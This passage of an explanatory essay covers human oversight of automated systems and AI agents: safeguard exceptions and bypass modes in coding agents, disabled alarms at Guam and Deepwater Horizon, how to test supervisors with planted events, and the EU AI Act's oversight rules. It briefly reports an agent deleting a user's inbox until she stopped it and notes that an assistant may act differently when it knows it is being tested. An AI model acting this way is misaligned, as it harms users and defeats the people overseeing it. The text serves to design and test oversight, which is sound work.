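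Some systems end exceptions whenever they restart, as many new cars do with emergency braking. This works better for a car that may be started twice a day than for a radar system that runs for months. It also works only if the restart doesn't reload the exception. Guam's system received new software in 1996, but the engineers had copied the old restriction into it. A coding agent could start each session with its protections on, so that a developer who wanted them off would have to turn them off every time. This would show whether developers in the 25% of sessions that run in bypass mode chose it for that session or left an old setting in place. But a developer who opens ten sessions a day might find this as tiresome as the prompts.

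An exception can also be narrower. The Cursor user wanted the agent to delete duplicates, so permission to delete those files during that task would have been enough. YoloFS, the system that holds back an agent's file changes for review, works roughly this way. When the agent tries to read or change something that no rule covers, YoloFS prompts the user about that file or folder. The user can also adjust the rules while the agent works, and so doesn't have to predict everything it will need. Fixed rules that didn't fit the task were a factor in 130 of the 290 reports.

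While its automated reviewer is on, Claude Code suspends any user's rule broad enough to let commands skip the reviewer. The rule applies again when the user changes mode. This disables the most dangerous rules without deleting anyone's settings, but someone who wrote such a rule on purpose may be surprised that it no longer works.

Narrow exceptions are harder to design when unnecessary alerts and real danger occur in the same place. The approach to Guam passes over high ground, where a low aeroplane is most at risk and where many of the unnecessary alerts may have come from. If they did, even a small exception would have covered the hill that flight 801 hit, and only better settings could have helped.

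### Showing that a safeguard is off

People can't compensate for a missing warning if they don't know it is missing. In September 2009, seven months before the explosion, an audit of Deepwater Horizon found that the fire and gas panel in the drillers' cabin was displaying several faults and an override, which left the system there inoperable. The driller and assistant driller on duty didn't know, even though the panel was in front of them and had probably looked that way for some time.

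People soon stop noticing an indicator light that is always on. A disabled safeguard is more likely to get attention if it is raised during a routine exchange of information, such as a shift handover, where the outgoing operator would have to name each disabled safeguard and say why it is off and until when. The people who depend on the safeguard, who at Guam were the pilots, should also be told that it is off. A crew that knew no controller would get an altitude alert might have checked its own altitude more carefully, though nobody can say whether flight 801's crew would have.

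Reports of what is disabled can also be incomplete, so someone has to test the safeguards. After the crash, the FAA recertified the altitude warning at all 193 sites that had it and found that the one at Fayetteville, North Carolina, had not been set up for a new radar. It also flew aircraft at 23 sites to see whether the warning would sound, and at Florence, South Carolina, it discovered a previously unknown area where the warning was inhibited. Until then, inspectors did not have to check the warning when they approved a new radar. A software team could do the equivalent by having its agent attempt a harmless but forbidden action once a month and confirming that something stops it.

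### Safeguards that nobody can switch off

The strongest argument for a safeguard that can't be removed is that removing it puts other people at risk. The passengers on flight 801 had no say in the restriction at Guam, and the people asleep on the rig may not have known about the silent detectors. Emergency braking protects the people in the car ahead as well as the driver who finds it annoying. A developer who runs an agent without safeguards on a company's database is risking other people's records.

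The people operating a system often know something its designer didn't. Some Ford F-150 owners fit a snow plough to the front bumper, where it could interfere with the braking system, so Ford lets them turn the system off. On Deepwater Horizon, an automatic engine shutdown might have prevented or delayed the explosions in the engine rooms, but the engines also powered the thrusters that held the rig in position. Without the thrusters, the rig could have drifted and damaged its connection to the well. The U.S. Coast Guard recommended more detailed international guidance on which shutdowns should be automatic and which manual.

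Rigid safeguards also lead people to work around them, which can leave people less protected than a limited exception would have. For example, when the sandbox blocked legitimate work and people could not get a limited exception, they ended up with no sandbox.

People may also learn to do the minimum that a safeguard requires. Cars that can steer themselves in a lane remind the driver to pay attention, and the alerts become more insistent if the driver doesn't respond. The IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* describes a study of 14 drivers who used such a system for a month. The lead researcher said the reminders were very effective at changing what drivers did. But the longer people had used the system, the sooner they took their hands off the wheel again after the alerts stopped. Fourteen drivers are too few to estimate how common this is. Making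 the reminders impossible to switch off would not prevent it, because the drivers responded to the alerts and then went back to what they had been doing. Many systems also monitor drivers poorly. The IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* reports that none of 14 systems met all the requirements for driver monitoring.

The share of people who keep a safeguard on when they have a choice is one guide to whether it can be made permanent. For emergency braking the share is 93%, so making it permanent imposes on few people and gives drivers little reason to look for a way around it. For audible speed warnings it is 14%, and making the current version permanent would annoy most drivers every day. But speeding endangers other people, and the drivers who most need the warning are probably among those who leave it off, so the decision can't rest on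 drivers' preferences alone. Manufacturers should first make the warning tolerable, for example by letting drivers set it to sound at 5 or 10 miles an hour over the limit, and then make some version of it permanent. Among drivers who used the sound, 53% had the warning start as soon as they exceeded the limit, compared with about 70% of those who used only the visual warning, which suggests that some people will accept a sound if it comes later.

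For software agents, a permanent minimum of safeguards makes most sense where an action affects others or can't be undone. Anthropic's reviewer is designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending code or passwords to an outside destination, and organisations can add their own prohibitions. A user who wants to take such an action has to leave the mode that uses the reviewer or run the command themselves, so the decision stays with the user rather than the agent. The minimum should also include the action log and a stop control outside the agent, because they don't interrupt anyone and people therefore have little reason to remove them. It doesn't need to cover changes to a developer's own project files if those can be reliably undone.

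Some experienced users already set roughly this limit themselves. In Vorwerck's article, the Nuro engineer lets the agent write all his code but checks its reviews of colleagues' work before they go out. A manager at the healthcare company Garner Health has set the reviewer not to approve messages to other people, and an engineer at the payroll company Gusto verifies each step by hand when the agent works on live systems. These careful users chose their precautions voluntarily. An employer that wants everyone else to take the same precautions can lock the setting centrally, provided it also gives staff a quick way to request an exception when the rule is wrong.

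## Testing whether people can notice and intervene

An employer who locks an agent's safeguards in place, or a resident who leaves every alarm on, may still not know whether anyone would catch a mistake in time. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to find out. A checklist records whether the system has certain features, such as a stop button or a training course for supervisors. An empirical test measures how often people detect and correct the system's errors while supervising it for a set time.

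A checklist takes little time, but OpenClaw would have passed an item about having a stop command even on the evening Summer Yue had to run to her computer to stop it. An empirical test takes more time and needs someone who knows how to run studies. Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest combining the two, using a test where the checklist leaves doubt. A basic test of the household assistant needs only a spare mailbox, a wet cloth and a few weeks.

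### A test for the household assistant

The tester, who might work for the manufacturer, plants harmless mistakes among the assistant's routine actions. The hub should create these mistakes, because the assistant may behave differently if it has information about the test. Before the test starts, the tester writes down the right response to each event and the deadline for responding.

| Planted event | Right response | Why it is harmless |
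|---|---|---|
| Approval request for an email that ends the lease | Refuse | The hub discards the email if she allows it |
| Notice of a second water filter order, with a six-hour veto period | Cancel within six hours | The order goes to a dummy shop |
| Wet cloth on the leak sensor, with a message that the valve did not close | Turn the brass handle within ten minutes | The floor is dry and the valve still works |
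| Agent deletes messages from a copy of her inbox | Stop it within one minute | The original inbox is untouched |

The copied inbox should be as large as the real one, since Yue's agent failed only on her full inbox.

Planted events should also be rare, so that the resident doesn't start to expect them. If she answers ten approval requests a week and one in 20 is a test, she will see a test every two weeks, and 20 tests will take 40 weeks. The tester can save time with a few long sessions of 100 requests, five of them planted. These sessions also show whether her attention falls. A session of 20 would be too short to show this, since the lowest refusal rate in Anthropic's experiment came after 50 or more prompts. The tester should choose the position of each planted event at random, because a decline could otherwise mean that the harder ones came last.

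A test needs to include some events that arrive when the user is busy, asleep or away. Suppose she responds in time to 90% of alarms while she is awake at home, 50% while she is out and 10% while she is asleep. If she spends 40%, 27% and 33% of her hours in those three states, her overall rate is 53%. A test run only in the evenings, when she is awake at home, would give a rate of 90%.

Everyone who may have to stop the assistant should practice stopping it with every device they would use: the phone with its screen locked, the laptop, the smart speaker, the button on the hub and the brass handle. They should repeat the practice with the internet off, and the son should try it without his mother's password. Each rehearsal should include a background task and a scheduled one, because otherwise a stop that ends only the visible task would look successful.

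### What to measure

| Measure | How to count it |
|---|---|
| Harmful actions allowed | Share of planted harmful actions that went ahead, including those she never saw |
| Legitimate actions refused | Share of correct actions that she refused or cancelled |
| Time to notice | From the first signal until she opens the message or goes to look |
| Time to effective stop | From the first signal until the last effect in the device's or mail server's own record |
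| Harm before the stop | Messages deleted, litres spilled or euros spent |
| Recovery | Share of the damage she reversed, and how long it took |
| Calibration of confidence | How sure she was, compared with how often she was right |
| Channels still on | Share of users who still have each notification, alarm and log on after eight weeks |

An average time to notice can look good because it leaves out the events a participant never noticed. If she noticed 12 of 20 events after an average of 40 seconds, the report should also state that she missed the other eight. The share of all events she handled before the deadline avoids this problem.

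To measure calibration, the tester should ask the participant how sure she was of a random sample of her answers, because asking after every answer would make her more careful. If she was 90% sure of each of ten answers and got six right, she was overconfident by 30 percentage points. This matters because a confident person is less likely to look further.

The last measure, whether people keep the alarm on, affects how to interpret the others. If people respond in time to 90% of leak alarms, but only 70% of homes still have the alarm on after eight weeks, the alarm leads to a timely response to at most 63% of leaks across all homes.

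*Challenges of Human Oversight*, a report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues on a 2025 research seminar, proposed further measures, including mental workload and the system's performance with and without supervision. Comparing performance with and without supervision shows how much the person adds. If an automated reviewer alone lets through ten of 100 harmful actions, and the reviewer and the resident together let through nine, asking her for approval stops only one more harmful action.

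### Why one rate misleads

A supervisor who refuses every action allows no harm, but she also makes the assistant useless. The table gives the two error rates for five imaginary supervisors. The last column gives d′, the measure used earlier for how well a leak sensor separates leaks from dry days.

| Supervisor | Harmful actions allowed | Legitimate actions refused | Can she tell them apart? |
|---|---|---|---|
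| Refuses everything | 0% | 100% | No |
| Allows everything | 100% | 0% | No |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 50% | No (d′ = 0) |
| Reads carefully | 10% | 5% | Yes (d′ = 2.9) |
| Reads carefully and refuses when in doubt | 4% | 15% | Yes (d′ = 2.8) |

The last two supervisors are about equally good at recognising harmful actions, but one refuses more readily. A company that reported only the first column could claim that a frightening red border around its prompts had improved supervision, when the border had only made people warier. The same calculation supports the consent ledger that Hossain and colleagues tested. People refused more legitimate requests with it, but d′ also rose, from about 1.3 with the short description to 1.8, so their judgment seems to have improved too.

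### How many test events are enough

Suppose the resident catches all 20 planted events. If her true miss rate is m, the chance of a perfect score is (1 − m)^20. The highest miss rate that would still produce a perfect score at least 5% of the time is:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139

After a test with no misses, she may still miss up to about 14% of such events, at 95% confidence. The table gives the number of events needed to rule out higher miss rates.

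| To be 95% confident that the miss rate is below | With no misses | With one miss | With two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 events | 46 events | 61 events |
| 5% | 59 events | 93 events | 124 events |

If a plant relies on an alarm and an operator to cut a risk tenfold, they can fail at most one time in ten. To show that they meet this limit, the plant would need at least 29 realistic drills without a miss, and few plants can run that many with one operator.

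Five events in one home provide less information than one event in each of five homes, because someone who misses the first event is more likely to miss the others. The usual correction divides the number of events by 1 + (k − 1) × ρ, where k is the number of events per home and ρ is the correlation between results in the same home. With five events in each of 100 homes and a correlation of 0.3, the 500 events provide about as much information as 227 independent ones.

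A tester comparing two designs needs about 82 independent events with each to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the miss rate from 40% to 20%. Detecting a fall from 10% to 5% takes about 435 with each. Studies with a dozen participants can find large problems but can't establish which of two decent interfaces is better.

### Side effects of planted events

Secret tests can make the resident less likely to respond to real alarms, because she might start to assume that every alarm is a test. Four secret tests a year would roughly double the number of alarms from the original leak sensor and cut the share that are real from about 9% to about 4%. The tester should plant only one or two leak alarms and explain each as soon as the resident responds. Secret smoke or gas alarms are too dangerous. An announced drill can show whether people know what to do in a fire, but not whether they would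 have noticed the alarm.

Tests can also make people more alert than they will be once the tests end. A company could avoid this by continuing to plant a few harmless approval requests indefinitely, so that it measures how users respond under normal conditions.

Everyone at home, and the neighbour with the key, should agree to the test beforehand and know which weeks it covers, though not the exact times. The landlord and the dog-walker haven't agreed to anything, so no test message should reach them. No test should suggest that a family member is hurt. A real alarm must immediately cancel all tests.

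The hub also has to exclude its tests from the data the assistant learns from. Otherwise, if the resident misses a planted filter order, the assistant could conclude that she wants two filters. At work, an employer who disciplines people for missing planted events will teach them to refuse everything.

### From the laboratory to the home

People in a laboratory may be more careful because they know someone is watching, but less careful because their own floors and emails are not at risk. Nobody knows which effect is larger for a given task, so testers can't correct a laboratory result by a fixed amount. Zhu and Cai observe a related gap in research on agents, where researchers often test checks and recovery only in environments they can reset.

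Records from real homes cover mistakes with real consequences, but they are incomplete because nobody complains about a mistake they didn't notice. Planted events partly fill this gap because researchers know when each one happened. It makes sense to compare designs in the laboratory first, then estimate the miss rate at home once the novelty has worn off, and then check that estimate against real incidents. Suppose the home test suggests that a resident catches 80% of wrong orders, but her bank statement shows three wrong orders in a year, of which she caught one. If the 80% were right, she would do that badly only about 10% of the time, so the planted orders may have been too easy to spot.

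Langer, Lazar and Baum note that nobody has settled how often to repeat such tests, for example after an update or a change of staff. Rehearsing the stop takes a few minutes, so a household can do it after every major update. The longer sessions make sense when the prompts or the underlying model change.

### What European law requires a tester to show

Article 14 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act requires that people be able to effectively oversee AI systems the Act classifies as high-risk while those systems are in use. Oversight must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and its context. The article lists what a supervisor must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate", and the measures above provide evidence of each ability.

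| Article 14 requires that the supervisor can | Evidence a tester could offer |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and detect anomalies | Share of planted faults noticed |
| Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output | How often people accept wrong output, compared with people who work without it |
| Interpret the output correctly | Correct answers to questions about what a message means |
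| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Harmful actions refused, and damage undone |
| Stop the system in a safe state | Time to effective stop, and the state it leaves behind |

The article sets no pass mark. Its wording on automation bias is also weak, because a person can be aware of a bias and still have it. A supplier could argue that a warning in the manual is enough, and a supplier who has only a checklist will prefer that reading. The better reading is that a warning that changes nothing fails the general requirement of effective oversight.

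Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, monitor it after sale and supervise its operation. Under Article 19, the provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Six months may be too short if people discover harm late.

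Article 26 also requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. VDE, a German technical association, lists further duties, including following the instructions for use and suspending the system if a risk or malfunction arises. A tester should therefore check whether the supervisor may press stop without asking a manager, and whether she has been trained to judge when to do so.

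None of these duties applies yet. They were due in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the products listed in Annex I. A system already on the market by then is exempt unless its design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

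### Which systems the law covers

Annex III covers uses such as hiring, credit scoring and parts of education and public administration. It also covers AI that serves as a safety component in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity, which includes some control rooms. A coding agent generally falls outside Annex III, even if it can delete a company's files.

AI in products is classed as high-risk mainly when it meets two conditions. It must be a safety component of a product under certain EU safety laws, and that product must require an assessment by an outside body. The Omnibus narrowed the first condition so that a component has a safety function only if its purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to people's health and safety or to property. The European Parliament and Council state that this excludes functions intended solely for convenience, automation or user assistance. A component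 can still qualify if its failure would endanger people or property.

Most home devices therefore fall outside the high-risk rules. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026) do not exclude consumer products as a category, but the Commission expects many smart home appliances to miss at least one condition. The law firm William Fry interprets the guidelines the same way for appliances meant for comfort or efficiency in *EU publishes draft guidelines on classification of high risk AI systems*. The household assistant's shopping, email and heating schedule would not count as high-risk. AI that shuts off a gas boiler to prevent an explosion might, because EU law requires outside assessment of gas appliances.

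The resident has no duty to supervise anything, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use a system for personal purposes. This leaves a gap even for a high-risk product at home, since Article 14 describes what the provider must give the deployer. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues list cases with no deployer, such as a smart toy, as an open question.

Separate safety laws cover cars, aircraft and, since the Omnibus, machinery, and most of the AI Act doesn't apply to them directly. The Commission must add matching requirements for machinery, which must apply by 2 August 2028.

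### The state of the standards

Companies usually show that they comply with EU product law by following a harmonised standard. Authorities then presume that the product meets the requirements the standard covers. As of early October 2026, the standards for logging and human oversight were still drafts.

*AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), which the German standards body DIN published in August, is the English text of prEN 18229-3, the draft on oversight. Its contents list includes clauses on how much time a supervisor has to react, cases where real-time intervention is technically infeasible, and testing for automation bias. The draft treats disregarding, overriding, reversing and moving to a safe state as separate functions. According to DIN, the public could comment until 7 October 2026.

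CEN's logging draft, *AI trustworthiness framework* (prEN 18229-1), went out for comment in May 2026, with publication planned for 30 May 2027. It ties how long logs are kept to the harm, so if the harm is irreversible, they must be kept until people can identify it and trace its cause. It also counts the absence of an expected change as an event, so a valve's failure to close belongs in the log.

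Two international documents are further along. Leon Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reports that the logging standard ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft by June. The comment period for DIN's draft *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025) closed in February 2026.

CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, may skip the final vote on a standard to save time if the consultation is favourable. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that comments from the consultation would then go into the next version. The first edition could therefore contain flaws that reviewers had already pointed out. Until the first edition appears, companies can use interim advice such as the *Human oversight guideline* (2025) from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor.

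### Do legal duties improve decisions or shift the blame?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) reviews 41 policies and concludes that people mostly can't provide the oversight the policies require. Green argues that a nominal human check does harm by making a faulty algorithm look acceptable and letting agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for it. He would require agencies, before deploying an algorithm, to justify using it at all and to show evidence that their form of oversight works.

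Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the person nearest a complex automated system, such as its supervisor, can absorb the blame and protect the technology's reputation, even if that person had little control over the system. She compares this to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The log entry "Valve opened, approved by resident" would shift blame in this way onto someone who had four seconds and a misleading prompt. Participants in the 2025 seminar imagined a similar case, in which a border agent named Otto sees his job shrink to a formality while new oversight rules are meant to keep him responsible.

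One reply is that such a person isn't exercising effective oversight. In work presented at the seminar, Sarah Sterz and colleagues argue that an effective supervisor needs enough control over the system, enough access to the relevant facts, and intentions that fit the role. In their view, meeting these conditions is equivalent to being morally responsible and having fitting intentions. Someone who lacks the information or the power to intervene therefore isn't morally responsible for the result. This is a good answer to who deserves blame, but an employer looking for someone to blame may not accept it.

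Another reply is that the AI Act requires more than a person's presence. Anne Lauber-Rönsberg, a lawyer at the seminar, explains that the provider has the main responsibility and must determine the oversight measures. The Act also has separate requirements for accuracy, robustness and risk management. Johann Laux (2023) accepts that supervisors are unreliable and proposes that institutions plan for their mistakes.

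These replies depend on how authorities enforce the law. Langer, Lazar and Baum warn that without concrete, testable standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and a company could defend it after an accident as the best possible. That would support both Green's and Elish's arguments. The experiments on approval requests support Green's doubts about what people can do, since testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. But approval rates also varied with the design of the prompt, which the provider controls, not the supervisor.

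The Act's duties don't apply until December 2027, so nobody can yet measure whether they improve decisions. Green's demand for evidence before deployment is compatible with the Act, and the test described here could supply some of that evidence. If a provider has to publish that trained supervisors missed 40% of planted errors, it becomes much harder to blame a supervisor for missing a real error.
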